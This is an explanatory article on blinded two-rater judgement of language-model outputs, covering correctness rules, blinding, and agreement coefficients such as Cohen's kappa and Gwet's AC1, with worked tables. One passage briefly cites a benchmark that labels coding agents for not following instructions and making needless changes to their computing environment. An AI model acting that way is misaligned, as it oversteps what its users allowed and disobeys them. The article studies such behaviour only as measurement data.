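# Blinded two-rater judgement of language-model outputs against written rules

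## How two reviewers judge an output against a written rule

Blinded two-rater judgement is a way to measure how often a language model's outputs are correct. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, and an output is the text or file it produces for one task. Two people, called raters, read each output separately, without knowing which system wrote it. Each gives a verdict on whether the output meets a correctness rule, a written statement of what an output must and must not contain to count as correct. If the two verdicts conflict, the researchers use a procedure they chose beforehand to reach one final label. Many published claims, such as that one chatbot gives safer medical advice than another, are based on such verdicts.

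### Why a program cannot simply compare strings

Having a program compare each output with a stored answer, character by character, takes less effort than using reviewers, but it works only when the model must pick from fixed options or return a bare number. It fails with free text because, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, the same point can be paraphrased in too many ways to list efficiently.

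Epstein (2026) found in *AusClinBench*, a test of models on Australian clinical rules, that exact matching can reject correct answers. It failed "the entire limb" because the stored key had an underscore between the last two words and no article. On nine questions with keys of this kind, the program marked 107 pairs of model and question as wrong even when the model had been given the governing rule. A script that standardised capitals, dashes, underscores and articles changed 25 of them to correct. Most of the others were paraphrases, which in Epstein's view only a human can judge. Epstein then rewrote the questions as multiple choice and the 107 fell to 16, but some of the drop may be only because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. This concern is justified, because a small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the answer options alone, without the questions, still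 picked the right option 83% of the time on one popular two-option test.

String matching can also produce false positives. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, gave models passages containing a planted falsehood, such as the claim that the BBC develops Adobe Illustrator. One model replied that Adobe develops it, "not the British Broadcasting Corporation". A search for the planted name counts that reply as accepting the falsehood. On questions chosen so that no model accepted the falsehood, such a search counted between 71% and 98% of the answers as accepting it, depending on the model.

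A second language model can now do much of this reading. Chandak and colleagues first had to grade answers by hand to test this. They found that recent models, given the reference answer, agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with each other.

### Systems X and Y

Suppose two systems, X and Y, answer the same 100 factual questions, giving 200 outputs. For each question, the researchers have a reference value, which is the answer they take to be right. Their rule counts an answer as correct if it states the reference value in any format and does not also commit to a conflicting one.

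One question asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the reference value is 19 March 1932. The answer "19/3/1932" clearly passes, since only the format differs, and "It opened in June 1930" clearly fails. The raters disagree about "It opened on 19 March 1932, though some records give 20 March." Rater A passes it because it commits to 19 March and only mentions the other date. Rater B fails it because it leaves a reader with two dates and no reason to discard the second. They disagree because the rule uses the word "commit", which allows both readings, and does not define it.

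Published rules differ on this point. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Its rule counts an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge, so an answer fails if it names the right footballer but adds that a teammate may have scored too. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the rule to let an answer hedge and mention several candidates, provided it eventually settles on the right one. Rater B could probably cite the first rule, and rater A the second.

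### The procedure from rule to report

Most later problems start with how the rule is written. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting language models for national use, cites an analysis of human-evaluation guidelines from the main language-technology venues. In that analysis, 77% of the guidelines had at least one recurring flaw, such as ambiguous definitions or unaddressed edge cases. Numerical answers that are close but not exact are a common edge case. Haas and colleagues handled them by writing a tolerance into the reference value, so that any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as correct when the exact answer is 8,282. Small counts of separate things must still match exactly.

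The raters then pilot the draft by applying it separately to a small set of outputs and comparing verdicts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) treats this as a test of the codebook (the social scientist's name for such a set of rules) rather than of the people who apply it. The pilot is meant to show how often the rule yields a clear classification. When pilot agreement is low, a project can retrain its raters, but *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) favors refining the guideline. Haas and colleagues looked for weak spots differently, by having an automated grader judge each answer ten times with the randomness turned up and then reading the answers on which its grades varied most.

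Raters who tune a rule together during piloting may come to share an understanding of it that they never wrote down. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, guarded against this by bringing in two annotators who had not helped develop the guideline. Their agreement on the benchmark's two scores was 0.90 and 0.78, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair, so the written text seems to have been enough. For systems X and Y, we assume that no answer like the one about the bridge came up in the pilot, and that "commit" stayed undefined.

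Next the researchers freeze the rule. If they change it midway, they judge early and late outputs by different standards, and anyone who has seen the scores can unintentionally choose wording that favours the model they prefer. Xiao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, compared three chatbots on a five-point scale and decided before testing that a 4 or a 5 would count as appropriate. Epstein revised questions after seeing results, but re-ran every model on them and said the old and new scores could not be compared. The researchers also set the pilot outputs aside, because the raters have already argued over them. *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o in Video-Based Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, in which instructors scored people's resuscitation technique, excluded its 20 calibration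 videos from all later analysis for this reason.

Two people can read 200 outputs in full, but not the 35,055 that Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected for *Curbside Chatbots*, their audit of the mental health advice of 41 models. The team drew a sample of 300 responses, and two of its eight coders read each one. The outputs that both raters judge are called the overlap sample, and agreement can be computed only on these. The team oversampled responses in which a model seemed to advise against a treatment or to give mixed advice. This provides more evidence on difficult cases, but the proportions in the sample no longer match those in the whole collection, so a percentage taken directly from the sample will be misleading.

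Someone other than the raters now removes the system names. In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, the researchers gave each transcript a random six-digit number and stored the list matching numbers to chatbots separately, where the physicians could not access it. The outputs of X and Y then go into one random order, preferably a different one for each rater. Raters tire and grow stricter or more lenient as they work, and shuffling spreads those changes over both systems. Raters can judge identical answers to the same question just once, which is how Ho and colleagues cut 7,704 rows to 2,265 judgements.

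Then the raters work through the outputs alone. *Thomson* attaches particular weight to this ordering, with independent rating first and discussion only afterwards. If raters talk first, a high agreement figure may record little more than who was the more persuasive. Suppose A and B return these verdicts on the 200 outputs:

| | B: correct | B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 150 | 10 |
| A: incorrect | 4 | 36 |

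The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 186 of 200 outputs, a raw agreement of 93%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two people who each pass most answers will often agree whatever they read. Chance-corrected coefficients try to remove this part. Researchers should compute either measure from the original verdicts, because once the reviewers have settled their 14 disagreements through discussion, agreement is 100% by construction. Ho and colleagues show a smaller effect of this kind. Their human rater changed 19 labels after discussion, and chance-corrected agreement with an automated grader rose from 0.960 to 0.975. They published both the original and the revised labels.

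Adjudication turns the conflicting verdicts on each of the 14 outputs on which A and B disagreed into one final label. A third person may decide, the raters may confer, or a larger panel may vote. Analysts then treat this final label, called the reference label, as the right answer. In most designs nobody rechecks the 186 outputs on which A and B agreed, so any mistake they both made stays in the reference labels.

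No one opens the key or counts how X and Y did until this is done. The report should give the rule in full and say who the raters were, what they did not know, how the researchers drew the sample and how they settled disagreements. It should also print the four numbers in the table, because a reader can calculate any of the usual coefficients from them but can't recover all four from a single coefficient.

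### What the raters should not know

Blinding means withholding information that could sway a verdict. Studies that call their raters "blinded" may withhold different things, the most familiar being the system's identity. A rater who admires a system may read its hedges generously, though only experiments can show how large such effects are. Raters can sometimes recognise a system even without its name. The physicians in the history-taking study could immediately recognise one arm because it consisted of multiple-choice exchanges, while the others were open conversation. In *Retrieval-augmented generation improves precision and trust of a GPT-4 model*, radiologists compared a plain chatbot with one that looked up references, and blinding was impossible because the second displayed its sources.

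That radiology comparison also used blinding to experimental condition, which matters when the same system is tested in two set-ups, such as with and without web search. Ho and colleagues showed their rater only the passage, the question, the two candidate answers and the output. But the rater was one of the paper's authors and so knew what result the team hoped for. Blinding to the hypothesis requires outside raters, and small teams often do without it. The coders in the Flathers audit, for example, also came from the study team.

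Blinding each rater to the other's ratings makes their judgements independent. The adjudicator can also be blinded to the source of each rating. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), one set of labels came from a person and the other from Google's Gemini model, and the reviewer who chose between them did not know which was which.

Raters whose verdicts are used to check an automated grader must not see the grader's verdicts, because they may simply agree with them. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), a person labelled 100 randomly drawn items without seeing the grader's verdicts. Flathers and colleagues used partial blinding. Their coders saw which treatments the automated judge had identified in each response, but not whether it had classified them as recommended. The highlighting could still influence what coders noticed, and the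 team added a free-text box for treatments the judge had missed.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how often two reviewers give the same verdict, and A and B did so on 186 of 200 outputs. Reliability means that the verdicts would be much the same if other competent raters applied the rule, or if A applied it again next month. Agreement between one pair on one sample is evidence for reliability, but rather limited evidence if the pair wrote the rule together. In the resuscitation study, the same instructors scored the performances again, from video, after a two-week gap, which tested more directly whether raters repeat their own judgements.

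Validity is whether the verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure. A mistake that Epstein found and corrected shows that verdicts can be highly consistent without being valid. One question asked how long a teenager should take preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever, and the answer key, taken from a 2017 review, required ten years or until age 21. The Australian guideline had since changed to a minimum of five years. Of 28 models, 19 gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while eight gave the superseded rule and were marked right. A program did the scoring, but two careful raters using the same key would have reached the same verdicts and agreed with each other almost perfectly, however often they repeated the exercise.

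### Where the procedure comes from

The statistics and much of the vocabulary come from content analysis, the systematic counting of themes in newspapers, broadcasts and other texts. Researchers who reported such counts had to show that different readers would assign the same categories. In 1954 Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed adjusting raw agreement for the number of categories. In 1955 William Scott proposed a coefficient that also accounted for how often coders used each category. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa, still the most familiar of these measures, in 1960.

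In the British Medical Research Council's trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, reported in 1948, two radiologists and a clinician read the chest films independently, without knowing which patients had received the drug, and then met to settle their disagreements. Many later trials gave this work to an adjudication committee, typically clinical experts with no part in the patients' care. Keeping assessment separate from care can make blinding easier. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) reviewed trials from 2010 in which at least some of the people involved knew who was getting which treatment. Independent assessors were blinded in 71% of the trials that used them, compared with 24% of trials where the patient's own doctor or carer did the assessing.

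The closest precedent in computing is the relevance judgement, a person's decision on whether a document meets a search request. Cyril Cleverdon's experiments at Cranfield in England, from the late 1950s, used such judgements to compare ways of indexing a library. The Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, applied the method to large collections. Its organisers pool the documents returned by competing search systems, and assessors judge them without seeing which system returned each one. Usually one assessor handles each request. When second and third assessors re-judged the same documents, they often disagreed with the first about individual documents, but the ranking of the search systems hardly changed.

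## Agreement statistics and what they compute

Raters A and B agreed on 186 of the 200 outputs from systems X and Y, a raw agreement of 0.93. A passed 160 of the outputs and B passed 154, so they would have agreed on about 132 if each had assigned that many passes at random. The chance-corrected coefficients are based on different assumptions about how raters guess, and on some data that difference alone changes the result from 0.3 to 0.9.

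### Models of chance

Let P stand for raw agreement and E for the agreement expected by chance. Most of the coefficients have the form

coefficient = (P − E) / (1 − E)

A value of 1 means the raters never disagreed, 0 means they agreed exactly as often as the model of chance predicts, and a negative value means they agreed less often than that. To write down E, let a and b be the shares of outputs that raters A and B pass, and let m be the average of a and b.

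**Cohen's kappa** calculates the agreement expected by chance as E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the two raters' pass rates. This assumes that each rater has their own pass rate but assigns passes without regard to the outputs. For A and B, E is 0.80 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.66. Their observed agreement is 0.93, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) = 0.79.

**Scott's pi** uses E = m² + (1 − m)². *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Cohen's formula lets the two raters have different probabilities of a positive verdict, while Scott's gives them the same one. Kappa is therefore somewhat higher than pi when one rater is more lenient than the other. A and B have similar pass rates, and their pi is also 0.79.

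**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − D/Dₑ, where D is the share of outputs on which the verdicts conflict. Dₑ is the share that would conflict if someone pooled all the verdicts, ignoring who gave them, and paired them at random. With two raters, two categories and N verdicts in total, Dₑ = 2 × (number of "correct" verdicts) × (number of "incorrect" verdicts) / (N(N − 1)). Together, A and B gave 314 "correct" and 86 "incorrect" verdicts, so Dₑ is 0.338 and alpha is 1 − 0.07/0.338 = 0.79. For two raters, alpha differs from pi only by a small-sample correction. But alpha can also handle any number of raters, missing verdicts and several kinds of scale, which helps when a pool of coders shares the work, as in the audit by Flathers and colleagues.

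**Gwet's AC1** uses E = 2m(1 − m). Kilem Gwet, a statistician, reasoned that raters guess only on the outputs they find hard. If a rater guesses by tossing a coin, the pair will agree half the time, so E should be half the share of outputs on which guessing happens. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts divide, as 4m(1 − m), which is 1 when the raters pass half the outputs and close to 0 when they pass nearly all of them. For A and B, E is 0.34 and AC1 is 0.89. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this E can never exceed 0.5, even if some of the raters classify at random. With two categories, Gwet's E equals 1 minus Scott's E. With q categories, E is the sum of mₖ(1 − mₖ) over all of them, divided by q − 1.

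**Prevalence-adjusted kappa** (PABAK) sets E at one half whatever the raters did, so the formula reduces to 2P − 1, which gives 0.86 here. For two categories, this is the coefficient that Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954. Because it depends only on P, it is raw agreement on a different scale.

All of these, apart from some versions of alpha, treat verdicts as unordered labels. On a five-point scale such as the one Xiao and colleagues used for chatbot replies, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the scores. The penalty is usually the distance itself (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights), and

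weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty) / (penalty expected by chance)

The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort Reddit posts about harms from AI into categories, and two annotators checked 129 of its assignments. Their kappa was 0.31 unweighted, 0.37 with linear weights and 0.47 with quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is also a poor fit if the analysis later reduces the scale to pass and fail. Xiao and colleagues counted a 4 or a 5 as appropriate, so if one rater gave a 3 and the other a 4, weighted kappa would fall only slightly even though the raters disagreed about whether the output was appropriate.

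### Two tables with the same raw agreement

Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs and agree on 92. In the skewed table below, nearly every output passes, as happens when a strong model answers easy questions. In the balanced table, about half pass.

| | Skewed table | Balanced table |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters: correct | 90 | 46 |
| Both raters: incorrect | 2 | 46 |
| A correct, B incorrect | 4 | 4 |
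| A incorrect, B correct | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Scott's pi | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on "correct" | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on "incorrect" | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Approximate 95% interval for kappa | −0.18 to 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.95 |

In the skewed table each rater passes 94 outputs, so kappa's E is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. Observed agreement exceeds this by 0.033 out of a possible 0.113, so kappa is 0.29. AC1's E is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113. Observed agreement exceeds this by 0.807 out of a possible 0.887, so AC1 is 0.91. In the balanced table both formulas give an E of 0.5, so the two coefficients are equal.

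The rows for the separate categories show that, in the skewed table, the raters agree much less on "incorrect" than on "correct". Agreement on a category is twice the number of outputs that both raters put in it, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. This is 180/188, or 0.96, for "correct" and 4/12, or 0.33, for "incorrect", so when one rater marks an output incorrect, the other does too only one time in three.

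How much this matters depends on what the verdicts are for. A team that only wants the pass rate need not worry much, because the rate will be between 90% and 98% however it settles the eight disputes. But collecting the model's errors, or comparing two models that are each right about 94% of the time, depends on the "incorrect" verdicts, and a different rater would change most of those to "correct".

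The intervals in the table come from a simple approximation, with n the number of outputs:

kappa ± 1.96 × √(P(1 − P)/n) / (1 − E)

This treats E as known, although the researchers estimate it from the same outputs. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt's fuller 1969 formula narrows the skewed interval to about −0.07 to 0.65 and leaves the balanced one unchanged. With either formula, the interval from 100 skewed outputs is too wide to distinguish raters who share only a high pass rate from raters who are reasonably good. The corresponding interval for AC1, about 0.85 to 0.97, is narrower because the formula divides by 0.887 instead of 0.113, not because the raters supplied more evidence about the incorrect outputs.

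### How large the overlap sample should be

Kappa's interval is wide in the skewed table because only ten of the 100 outputs drew an "incorrect" verdict from either rater. A team planning an overlap sample should therefore first consider how many outputs from the rarer category it will contain. By the fuller formula, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.10 would take about 113 outputs in the balanced table's proportions and nearly 1,300 in the skewed table's.

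Published tables can give much smaller sample sizes. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, in which three readers interpreted scans of hip and knee prostheses, took its sample size from a table that Sim and Wright published in 2005. The study needed 59 scans to test kappa against a value of 0.50 with 90% power. Researchers must guess the prevalence before using such a table, and a sample size that suits balanced data will be too small for a strong language model. If 94% of outputs are correct, a sample of 59 will contain about three or four incorrect ones.

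Oversampling difficult outputs, as Flathers and colleagues did, takes less work but changes kappa. The more even balance of labels raises it, and the harder cases lower it. If the team has recorded how heavily it sampled each group, it can reweight the four counts to their original proportions before computing any statistics.

### The prevalence paradox and Gwet's remedy

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990, in a paper whose title begins "High agreement but low kappa". In the better known one, which the skewed table illustrates, raw agreement is high but kappa is low because one category dominates. The other is that, for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters' pass rates differ more. If two raters agree on 60 of 100 outputs, kappa is 0.13 when they pass 60 and 70 outputs, and 0.26 when they pass 60 and 30. In a companion paper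 the same year, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement on positive and negative cases separately, alongside kappa.

Gwet wanted a better single number and, in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, attributed the paradox to an inadequate formula for expected agreement. This criticism has some merit. Kappa's E grows as the pass rate approaches 100%, as if raters guessed more when nearly everything passes, but a person reading 94 plainly correct answers probably guesses very little. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, applied kappa and AC1 to diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients and preferred AC1 as the more stable (*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, 2013). The raters were clinicians who held two interviews some weeks apart. Nobody had an independent record of the correct diagnoses, so the comparison could show that AC1 varied less,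 but not that it was nearer the truth.

The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when a rater has no information about the outputs. If two people each pass 94% of outputs at random, they agree 88.7% of the time. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.87. If one rater reads carefully and passes 94 outputs out of 100, and another passes all 100 unread, raw agreement and AC1 are both 0.94, while kappa is exactly 0. AC1 also depends on prevalence, though less steeply than kappa and in the opposite direction. If raw agreement stays fixed, AC1 rises as the pass rate moves away from one half.

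AC1 also depends on how many labels the rule has. Suppose the rule behind the balanced table had a third label, such as "not attempted", that neither rater used. AC1 would rise from 0.84 to 0.89 although no verdict had changed, and kappa would stay the same.

The two sides disagree about what a reliability coefficient is for, not about the arithmetic. Kappa, pi and alpha measure how well the raters distinguish one output from another, and when nearly all outputs are alike, there is little to distinguish. AC1 and the prevalence-adjusted kappa are closer to the share of verdicts that another rater would repeat. The same dataset can be poor by the first standard and good by the second, as the skewed table is.

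### Tests against known reliability

One way to choose between the coefficients is to test them on ratings whose reliability is known by other means. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, did this by asking more than 300 people online to judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers. They designed the bars so that a rater who could not see the difference would guess between the longest and the second longest. Two raters who are both guessing will agree on the wrong bar about as often as on the right one. The researchers therefore took chance agreement to be twice the rate of shared wrong answers, and true reliability to be raw agreement minus chance agreement.

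The researchers assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgements. The sessions differed in difficulty, number of categories (two, four, six or eight) and skew (50:50, 75:25 or 99:1). Raw agreement tracked true reliability most closely, accounting for 84% of its variance across sessions, compared with 72% for AC1 and 31% each for kappa, pi and alpha. AC1 was closest in value, with an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for raw agreement and 0.32 for kappa. With two categories, the usual case for a correctness rule, true reliability averaged 0.54, while the average estimates were 0.70 for raw agreement, 0.47 for AC1 and 0.23 for kappa.

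Skew distorted kappa the most. Between the 50:50 and the 99:1 sessions, kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.56. AC1 rose too much with the number of categories, from 0.47 with two to 0.66 with eight, while true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. Difficulty produced the chance agreement, which rose from 0.02 with the easiest bars to 0.38 with the hardest. None of the formulas captured this rise. AC1's estimate of chance agreement (E) rose only from 0.15 to 0.19, and kappa's fell from 0.63 to 0.51.

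This is good evidence that a low kappa alone does not prove careless rating, but weaker evidence that raw agreement or AC1 is the right measure for correctness verdicts. Zhao and colleagues defined true reliability as a difference, on the same scale as raw agreement, whereas kappa estimates a ratio. In a 99:1 session, raters could also misjudge every rare case and lose only one point in 100. A test that scored raters on finding the rare cases would probably have ranked the coefficients differently. Because the team built its sessions by resampling, the experiment does not show how people rate when they work through 99 similar items in a row, which is roughly what raters of a strong model do.

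### Landis and Koch's labels

Many papers translate a coefficient into words with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, 0 to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics* notes that Landis and Koch recommended their benchmarks as a guide while acknowledging that they were arbitrary. Other authors drew the lines elsewhere. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but "fair to good" on Joseph Fleiss's. Krippendorff's thresholds, as usually read, allow only tentative conclusions from an alpha of 0.70.

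No set of cut-offs could work everywhere, because kappa depends on prevalence as well as on the raters. If two raters each misjudge 5% of outputs at random, they agree on 90.5% of outputs from any system. Their kappa is 0.81, or "almost perfect", when the system is right half the time, but 0.45, or "moderate", when it is right 95% of the time. The same people applying the same rule will therefore tend to get lower labels as models improve, and a kappa from a 2023 benchmark is not comparable with one from a benchmark that current models have nearly solved. AC1 moves the other way in this example, from 0.81 to 0.89. A label like "fair", which fits the kappa of 0.22 in a Hausa-language medical study discussed later, means little unless the reader knows how the verdicts were split between categories.

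The Landis and Koch labels are even more problematic when applied to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a 2025 review, warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the labels are inappropriate for AC1. Some researchers treat the two coefficients alike. The study of prosthesis scans, for instance, used 0.80 as the threshold for excellent agreement on both.

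### Papers that set kappa aside

Several 2026 papers on language models cite the paradox as a reason to discount kappa or leave it out. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied whether automated judges favour answers that display citations. For their human checks, they report AC1 and the prevalence-adjusted kappa "instead of Cohen's kappa", which they say collapses on skewed data. In one check, two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 184, with an AC1 of 0.918. They both called the answers equivalent in 183 pairs, agreed on a different label for one, and disagreed on 16. If one annotator chose "equivalent" in each of the 16 disagreements, kappa would be about 0.1 at most.

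The omission does little harm to the claim, because the team wanted to know whether most pairs were equivalent, and the count of 183 measures that directly. But the data provide almost no evidence that the annotators could recognise a real difference in that set. Another check in the same paper shows that skew alone does not lower kappa. The annotators labelled 100 pairs with a moderate gap in quality. They both gave the same label to 91 of them and agreed on the other nine as well. Kappa would be 1, because a skewed distribution only magnifies the effect of disagreements, and there were none.

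In a study by Rowe and colleagues, two annotators judged whether 100 machine-written summaries were factual. They agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.292 and an AC1 of 0.910, almost exactly the figures of the skewed table. The only counts that fit these figures are 90 summaries that both annotators passed, 2 that both failed, and 8 disagreements split five to three. Rowe and colleagues attribute the low kappa to prevalence and take AC1 and raw agreement as showing strong reliability.

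After discussion, the annotators judged 93% of the summaries factual, leaving seven failures. Both had independently caught only two of these, and the other five came from summaries they had initially disagreed on. The 93% is fairly safe, but a single annotator from this pair would have been poor at detecting false summaries. In a smaller check of 14 posts, one annotator gave every post the same verdict, so kappa was 0, while AC1 was 0.835. That annotator matched the pair's final labels on 13 of the 14 posts, but could have done so without reading them.

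Prevalence can also be wrongly blamed for a low kappa. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, compared three automated judges with human labels on 200 runs of coding agents. They found several kappas near or below zero and attributed them largely to the paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because one label is rare. This is plausible for rare violations such as needless changes to the computing environment, where Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human labels on 92.5% of runs but had a kappa of −0.01. It is not plausible for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether the agent had followed its instructions. Raw agreement there was only 68.5% and kappa was −0.12, as one would expect of a poor judge. On whether the agent had read the right files, Gemini reached a kappa of 0.85 and Claude only 0.08. Both were compared with the same human labels, so the prevalence of those labels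 cannot explain the gap.

In *ADVERSABENCH*, Khandelwal (2026) interprets a similar result in the opposite way. Three automated judges decided whether a weak model had failed on prompts written to make it fail, and it nearly always had. Two of the judges agreed on 87% of verdicts, slightly below the 87.3% expected by chance, which gave a kappa of −0.053. One of these judges passed a single output and the other passed three, and the figures imply that they had none in common. Khandelwal concludes that the judges agreed mostly because failures were common, and suggests reporting disagreement separately for each type of task. The panel never split on reasoning tasks but split on a third of the instruction-following ones.

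### A low kappa that was a warning

One pair of raters is usually not enough to tell whether a low kappa reflects prevalence or poor rating. A check published in November 2026 can test this because it had a third rater and a set of control outputs. The check is part of *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much models gain from reasoning in writing before they answer. Two programs scored the answers. The strict scorer accepted a correct answer only in the required format, and the content scorer also accepted it in other formats. Three authors then compared 384 outputs with the reference answers, without seeing either program's scores.

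The study also calls its raters A, B and C. A and B each judged 242 outputs, including 100 that they both judged. C, the lead author, judged the same 242 as B.

| Pair | Outputs | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 100 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| A and B | 100 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| B and C | 242 | 0.888 | 0.46 | not given |

Prevalence is not a good explanation for the kappa of 0.38 between A and B. A and C judged the same 100 outputs, so prevalence should have lowered their kappa too, but it did not. The published figures imply an E of about 0.74 for A and B and about 0.70 for A and C, so the correction was nearly the same for both pairs. The difference was in the number of disagreements, 16 for A and B and 3 for A and C. Sampling error is not a good explanation either, since the simple formula gives intervals that don't overlap, roughly 0.10 to 0.66 for A and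 B and 0.79 to 1 for A and C.

If all verdicts other than "correct" are grouped into a single category, A and B's agreement on that category was roughly 0.47, compared with about 0.92 for A and C. This means that when A or B put an output in that category, the other did too only about half the time.

The AC1 of 0.82 is partly due to the number of labels. The three raters were unanimous on 83 of the 100 shared outputs and split two to one on 16. All three must have differed on the remaining output, so they had at least three verdicts to choose from. With only two categories, the same raw agreement and kappa would give an AC1 of about 0.78. The difference comes from the third option, which the raters can hardly have used often.

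The control outputs, which both programs had marked wrong and which were mixed in among the others, indicate that rater B was too lenient. Rater A marked 1 of 23 as correct, rater C marked 0 of 26, and rater B marked 12 of 27. Both programs could have been mistaken about some of these outputs, but then A and C should have passed more than one between them. On the 16 shared outputs where A and B disagreed, C agreed with A on 14, with B on 1 and with neither on 1.

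The raters judged 215 outputs that the strict scorer had rejected and the content scorer had accepted. They confirmed 95.3% as correct with B's verdicts kept, and 98.1% when the team replaced B's verdicts outside the shared set with C's. B had therefore rejected some answers that C accepted, so B was not simply lenient. Ariel and colleagues published both figures and the agreement between every pair of raters. The substitution warrants some caution because C is the lead author, though A's close agreement with C supports it.

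The kappa of 0.38 was therefore a correct warning. If the team had used only raters A and B and reported only AC1, readers would have seen 0.82, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, even though one of the two raters passed 44% of the control outputs. The team needed the third rater and 27 control outputs to find out which of the two was at fault, because kappa could not show this.

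## Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Agreement coefficients compare one rater with another, never with the right answer. To get from agreement to accuracy, researchers need an assumption about how raters make mistakes. The simplest is that each rater is right with probability p on every output, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Such raters agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)², since with only two possible verdicts two wrong ones must match. So

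agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.9, agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If p is 0.1, it is 0.01 + 0.81, which is also 0.82. Solving for p gives

p = (1 ± √(2P − 1)) / 2

where P is raw agreement and 2P − 1 is the prevalence-adjusted kappa. For raters A and B, who agreed on 93% of the outputs from systems X and Y, p is either 0.96 or 0.04.

Most researchers would dismiss 0.04, usually correctly, but they would be relying on what they know about the raters rather than on the agreement figure. Raters can also be wrong nearly every time on part of a test. Anyone who applied the superseded answer key to Epstein's question about rheumatic fever would have misjudged 27 of the 28 models.

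The two raters may also differ in accuracy. If they are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, agreement determines only the product (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). An agreement of 0.82 could therefore come from two raters who are each right 90% of the time, or from one who is always right and one who is right 82% of the time.

### Mistakes that raters share

Keeping raters apart makes their work independent, but not necessarily their errors. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two equally accurate raters, so that ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both raters always go wrong on the same outputs. Then

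agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

| Accuracy of each rater | Agreement, ρ = 0 | Agreement, ρ = 0.5 | Agreement, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 1 |

Raters who are right 80% of the time and make many of the same mistakes can agree more often than independent raters who are right 90% of the time. Raters who make all the same mistakes always agree, whatever their accuracy.

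One reason two raters may agree on a wrong judgement is that they had similar training. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews methods for data that contain classification errors. Walter and Irwig expect errors to be positively correlated, because clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. For example, two doctors judging a chatbot's medical advice may both have learned a dose that has since changed. Walter and Irwig add that mistakes are more likely on borderline cases, so even raters with nothing in common will tend to misjudge the same difficult outputs.

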